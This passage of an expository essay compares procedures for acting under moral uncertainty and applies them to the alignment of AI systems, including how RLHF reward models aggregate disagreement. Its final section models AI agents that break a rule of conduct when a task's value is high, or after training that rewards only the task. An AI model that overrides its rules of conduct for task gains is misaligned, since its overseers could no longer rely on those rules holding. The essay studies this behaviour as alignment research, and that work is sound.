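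The main argument for the method is that we already treat uncertainty about facts this way. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord imagine Sophie, who is sure that eating a person is wrong but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience, a factual question, or about what makes something a person, a moral question. It would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, reply that uncertainty about facts usually comes with a common scale, such as dollars at a casino, while uncertainty between moral theories may not. Sophie's case doesn't answer this objection, because both of her doubts concern the same wrong and so share a scale. The argument therefore supports the method only where theories can be compared. MacAskill,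 Bykvist and Ord limit this part of their case in the same way, though they argue elsewhere in their book that comparisons are often possible.

Sensitivity to stakes is attractive in moderation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone with 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% that it is as bad as cannibalism. If they only slightly prefer the taste of meat, they should probably avoid it. But the same reasoning can let theories that hardly anyone believes determine how we should act, a problem critics call fanaticism. For example, on a theory that killing an insect is as bad as killing a human being, almost everything we do has enormous stakes, so a credence of one in a thousand might be enough to determine how we should live.

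### Letting the theories bargain

In bargaining, each theory tries to improve on what would happen without a deal. The trustee chooses the option, or the lottery between options, that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^0.6 × (u₂ − d₂)^0.4,

where u₁ and u₂ are the scores on the two views, d₁ and d₂ are the scores if they fail to agree, and the exponents are her credences. This is a weighted form of a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. If failure would give each view its worst score, 0, farming part of the island comes to 0.7. The best lottery between the other two options comes to only 0.51. Nobody has to compare the theories, because multiplying all of one view's scores by ten multiplies every product by the same amount.

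If the trustee had to farm all of the island or none of it, she would draw lots, with a 60% chance of farming it and a 40% chance of leaving it as wilderness. This is the calculation that gave Brennan and Lo's creatures their best mixture of actions, with credences in place of the chances of sun and rain.

A weakness of the method is that theories don't really negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Suppose we decide that without a deal the island would stay as it is. A negotiator for the nature view would then already have the best outcome and could refuse any other, so the trustee would leave the island wild.

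The result also depends on which decisions the theories bargain over together. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny is torn equally between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. Under utilitarianism, the donation matters most and should go towards preventing extinction, while under common-sense morality, not killing matters most. If the theories bargain over each choice separately, Jenny tosses a coin each time, and each theory's expected score is 0 on a scale from −10 to 10. If they bargain over both together, she kills nobody and gives to preventing extinction, which scores 9 on each theory. Ideally, the theories would bargain over all of her decisions at once, but nobody could work that out.

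Donors often handle moral doubt by splitting their money in proportion to their credence in each moral view. Kaczmarek and colleagues like this idea but show that it can waste all the money. A donor torn between a view that favours more births and one that favours fewer would fund both a fertility programme and a contraception programme, whose effects cancel out. Malaria nets would be better by both views, and representatives of the two views would agree on them if they could bargain. Bargaining can also recommend a simple split between two good causes, whereas maximising expected choiceworthiness gives everything to one cause unless extra money does less and less good there. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the Nash formula rates staking the whole sum on a suitably weighted coin toss as highly as splitting it, and few donors would accept that gamble. They tentatively conclude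 that maximising expected choiceworthiness, with suitably scaled theories, is better than bargaining.

### A parliament in one person's head

Bostrom's moral parliament gives the negotiations rules. In Newberry and Ord's version (*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, 2021), the trustee imagines 60 delegates for the human view and 40 for the nature view. They negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Without a deal, the expected score is 0.6 for the human view and 0.4 for the nature view. Farming part of the island scores 0.7 on both views, so all the delegates vote for it. If it scored only 0.5 on both, the delegates for the human view would reject it.

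Even a large majority has a reason to compromise under this rule, because it might lose the draw. To avoid binding the trustee to an unlucky draw, Newberry and Ord have the delegates believe that there will be a lottery, but then let the option with the most votes win. A real parliament would soon notice that no lottery takes place, but these delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate what they believe.

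The parliament can still produce Condorcet's cycle if three theories each have a third of the delegates. It also needs rules about who sets the agenda and what counts as one decision. Newberry and Ord accept that finding the best rules may be roughly as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

The table shows where the procedures part over the island.

| Procedure | What the trustee does |
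|---|---|
| Most credible theory | Farms the whole island |
| Expected choiceworthiness, equal stakes | Farms part of it |
| Expected choiceworthiness, stakes ten times higher on the nature view | Leaves it wild |
| Bargaining, if failure gives each view its worst score | Farms part of it |
| Bargaining, if failure leaves the island as it is | Leaves it wild |
| Moral parliament | Farms part of it |

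The compromise does well here because it scores nearly as high under each view as that view's top option. The procedures differ most when no such compromise exists, which is also when people most need a procedure.

### Agreeing on rules instead of goals

Rawls thought that free people would never all accept the same moral theory. He hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. A Christian might support religious freedom because she thinks forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because he thinks governments should not judge religious beliefs. Such a consensus is more stable than a truce, which either side would break once it was strong enough to win.

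People don't need to share premises if they can agree on results. Kloumann and Tygert offer a parallel from mathematics. One way of building calculus assumes that infinitely small numbers exist and another assumes that they don't, but mathematicians can use either to solve the same problems.

The consensus includes only people Rawls considered reasonable, meaning those willing to live with others on fair terms. Someone who rejects those terms can complain that the agreement left them out. The consensus also covers only basic political principles. The trustee's two views might both rule out poisoning the island's water, but they would still conflict over farming.

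Another approach is to limit what people or machines may do, rather than give them a single objective. Kloumann and Tygert prefer this for algorithms that deal with people. They would copy the legal system, which prohibits certain things and reacts when something goes wrong, because they think boundaries hold up better than objectives under uncertainty, disagreement or corruption. They make an exception when too many people push at the boundaries.

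But limits don't determine which of the options they allow is best. A rule against destroying the last habitat of any species might stop the trustee from farming the whole island, but she would still have to choose between the two remaining options. If two limits conflict, she has to rank them, and people who disagree about goals are likely to disagree about that ranking too.

### Keeping several value systems as insurance

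All these procedures produce one choice or one set of rules. A society could instead keep several value systems, in case the most popular one turns out to be mistaken or stops working. Populations that face shared risks can grow faster when their members behave differently from one another, and a variety of values might protect a society in the same way.

Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, argue that migration and economic change repeatedly left societies with inherited customs that no longer suited their conditions. The customs then evolved through selection, through parents adapting what they taught their children, and through borrowing from neighbours. On this theory, differences in the diversity of prehistoric populations contributed to differences in their capacity to adapt. Data on folklore, music and attitudes fit the theory's predictions, including that societies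 with more diverse ancestors have more diverse cultures today. This is good evidence about where diversity comes from but weaker evidence that it protects anyone, since varied ancestors could have passed on varied customs even if the variety was useless.

Ashraf and Galor argue in *Cultural Diversity, Geographical Isolation, and the Origin of the Wealth of Nations* that isolated societies became less diverse and did better at farming as a result, but that their rigidity later delayed their industrialisation. If so, diversity is a disadvantage while conditions are stable and helps only when they change.

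One drawback of diversity is that people with different values find it harder to work together. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, in *Paradox of Diversity in the Collective Brain*, argue that diversity offers the greatest potential for innovation but also makes organisations and societies harder to run. According to Galor (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation and the Uneven Emergence of Large-Scale Cooperation*, conflict often magnified division in places that lacked the cultural foundations for large-scale cooperation. If a society splits into warring camps, it loses the protection that diversity was meant to provide.

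Insurance against moral error is also harder to use than insurance against changing conditions. Everyone can see when a change in climate makes one group's way of life fail, but a prosperous society can treat animals or foreigners wrongly without any visible harm to the people in charge. Dissenters help only if others listen to them, so the society also needs free argument and some way for a minority view to win.

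Someone who thinks a neighbouring community treats its daughters cruelly will not want to preserve that community's values in case they turn out to be useful, because the daughters would suffer to make everyone else safer. We can often keep an idea without keeping the practice, by preserving books and letting people defend the idea in public. This loses some knowledge that only practitioners have, but that loss seems acceptable when the practice harms people who can't leave. The case for diversity is much stronger for ways of life whose members chose them and can leave, as the Shakers could.

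### Choices that are hard to reverse

Insurance matters most when a mistake would be permanent. Suppose farming would destroy the island's wildlife for good, but the trustee could leave the island wild for ten years and then decide. Assume that the two views have equal stakes, that those ten years account for a tenth of the island's value, and that she will know by the end of them which view is right.

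If she farms the whole island now, the expected value is 0.6. Waiting gets her 0.9 if the human view is right (a 60% chance), because she starts farming late, and 1 if the nature view is right (a 40% chance). The expected value of waiting is therefore 0.94, far better than farming now, even though she thinks farming is probably right.

The advantage of waiting comes entirely from what she learns. If she knows no more in ten years than she does now and then farms the island, waiting is worth 0.58, slightly less than farming at once. Those who want to postpone a decision about humanity's values should therefore be able to explain how we would learn more. Waiting can also be dangerous if someone less careful can act first.

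Lock-in occurs when a society or a machine adopts values that nobody can later change. Its defenders want to keep good values from eroding, but the trustee's example shows what they would give up if those values turned out to be wrong. Tolerance can be locked in too. A constitution that forbade people to settle on one way of life would bind later generations as firmly as one that imposed a religion, although it would leave individuals more room.

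### One reward function for many people

Companies that train AI language models already have to combine the values of people who disagree. In the usual method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same question. The developers fit a reward function, which gives each answer a number, and then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the standard formula says that people prefer A with probability

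1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The formula treats disagreement as noise around one shared opinion. But suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A Borda count with two points for first place and one for second gives B an average of 1.4 points, A 1.2 and C 0.4. B wins, although 60% of people prefer A to both B and C.

The reward function does the same. If people compare each pair equally often, the best fit sets the rewards at about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, so the function predicts that only 42% of people prefer A to B. This happens because the best fit makes each answer's average predicted win rate equal its actual one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards produce the Borda ranking, which orders answers by how often they win on average.

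The identity behind this result goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed what the result means for language models trained on comparisons from people with different values. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), the result requires enough comparisons to show what share of people prefer each answer to every other, and a reward function that can give each answer its own reward.

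Even then, the ranking depends on which answers people see. B comes out ahead of A only if C makes up more than a fifth of the answers in the comparisons. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so a few more paraphrases of C could change the winner without anyone changing their opinion. Procaccia and colleagues have proposed giving less weight to answers that have many near-copies, but someone must then decide how similar two answers have to be to count as near-copies.

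When the conditions fail, the result may be better or worse. Some developers replace each set of votes with the majority's choice before fitting the rewards, and A then wins. Real reward functions also can't set each reward separately, because they have to cover answers nobody has compared. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can make a function rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second, which violates the Pareto principle.

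Whether A is the better answer depends on how strongly each group feels, which we can't reliably infer from the comparisons. Asking each person for more comparisons helps. Under some assumptions about how people's preferences are structured, we need two comparisons per person, rather than one, to work out how many people of each type there are.

Developers can also do without a single reward function. Nash learning from human feedback finds the mixture of answers that does best against any rival mixture when people compare an answer drawn from each. It selects A in the 60/40 example and gives each option in Condorcet's cycle a probability of one third. Halpern and colleagues report that, when each person makes only one comparison, the method has the best possible worst-case guarantee for total welfare under the standard formula. It still can't measure how strongly anyone feels.

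### Stating who gains and who loses

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing a system by its effect on each person's welfare. It assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an outcome's features. The system's impact is a list of how much more of each feature its choices deliver than random choices would.

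Suppose a chatbot's impact is 0.3 for bluntness and 0.1 for detail. Someone who gives these weights of 1 and 2 gains 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. Someone who dislikes bluntness, with weights of −2 and 1, loses 0.5. A planner can then look for the impact that gives the highest total welfare without anyone losing more than, say, 0.2, and find a system that produces it. Wojtowicz and colleagues try this with people's real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems.

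They also examine a method in which a randomly drawn person chooses the system, so nobody has a reason to lie about their preferences. In our example, this gives a 60% chance of a system that suits the majority and a 40% chance of one that suits the minority, the same odds the trustee reached when she couldn't compromise.

The proposal improves on a reward function that hides disagreements by making them easier to see, but it doesn't settle them. To add up gains and losses, the planner must already have everyone's utility in the same unit, and the limit of 0.2 is a moral choice. People's utilities also may not be weighted sums of the features the planner listed.

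### Objectives that admit uncertainty

Eckersley concludes from the impossibility theorems about populations that systems with power over people's lives shouldn't have an exact objective. A system could instead leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or assign probabilities to several complete rankings, which might give, for example, a 70% probability that one outcome is better than another.

He proves that doubting just one comparison isn't enough. Four populations led from 1 billion people with welfare of 100 to 200 billion people with welfare of 3. If we accept each step, transitivity implies that the last population is better than the first, so we can't doubt that comparison alone. At least two of the conditions must be in doubt. A moral parliament doesn't avoid the theorem either, if its votes produce a complete ranking.

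A system with uncertain objectives still has to decide what to do. It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, or look for a clearly better option. Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing may be the worst option in an emergency, and the person may be just as unsure as the system. If the system uses probabilities, it faces the trustee's problem again and needs one of the procedures above. Uncertainty is still valuable when it makes a system stop and ask before doing something irreversible, though Eckersley only conjectures that it would prevent severe accidents.

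### Learning the trade-off from experience

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies Brennan and Lo's model to AI agents with two objectives, to complete a task and to follow a rule of conduct. When the two conflict, the environment rewards one or the other. Developers copy the agents that chose the rewarded action and discard the rest. As in the original model, the agents multiply fastest in the long run if they choose each action as often as the environment rewards it.

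An agent that combines its objectives with fixed weights can't do this in every situation. Suppose the same formula as before gives its probability of choosing the task, with r(A) replaced by the task's value and r(B) by the rule's value, 5. If the task is worth 2, the agent breaks the rule about 5% of the time. If the task is worth 8, it breaks the rule about 95% of the time, even if people never reward it for doing so.

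An agent can instead learn the trade-off in each situation by counting rewards. Brennan and colleagues call this socialisation when the rewards come from people. Suppose the agent starts with one imaginary reward for each action and then sees people reward the rule 100 times in a row. It will now choose the task with probability 1/102, or about 1%. If developers then train it where only the task earns rewards, it will break the rule about 10% of the time after ten rounds and half the time after 100. If people had rewarded the rule 1,000 times, it would take 1,000 rounds to reach one half. An agent that remembers only its last 50 rounds would lose everything it had learned from people after 50 rounds of this training.

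The model assumes that the environment rewards the right things. If 60% of rewards favour one view and 40% the other, the agent learns to follow the first 60% of the time and the second 40%, whether or not either is right. Rewards from a badly designed environment can make bad values just as hard to remove as good ones. Brennan and colleagues found broadly similar behaviour in small neural networks, but this is weak evidence about large language models.

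Who supplies the rewards therefore matters a great deal. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that most of the papers never define values and use preferences instead. They warn that as developers replace human judges with AI models, people may lose ways to contest the values the systems learn.

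Developers can also build in a prohibition that no later experience can weaken. Brennan and colleagues think this makes sense when a single violation could be disastrous, but point out that an agent can't unlearn a mistaken prohibition. A developer who is only 60% sure of a rule should usually let the agent learn it, unless breaking it even once could do irreversible harm.
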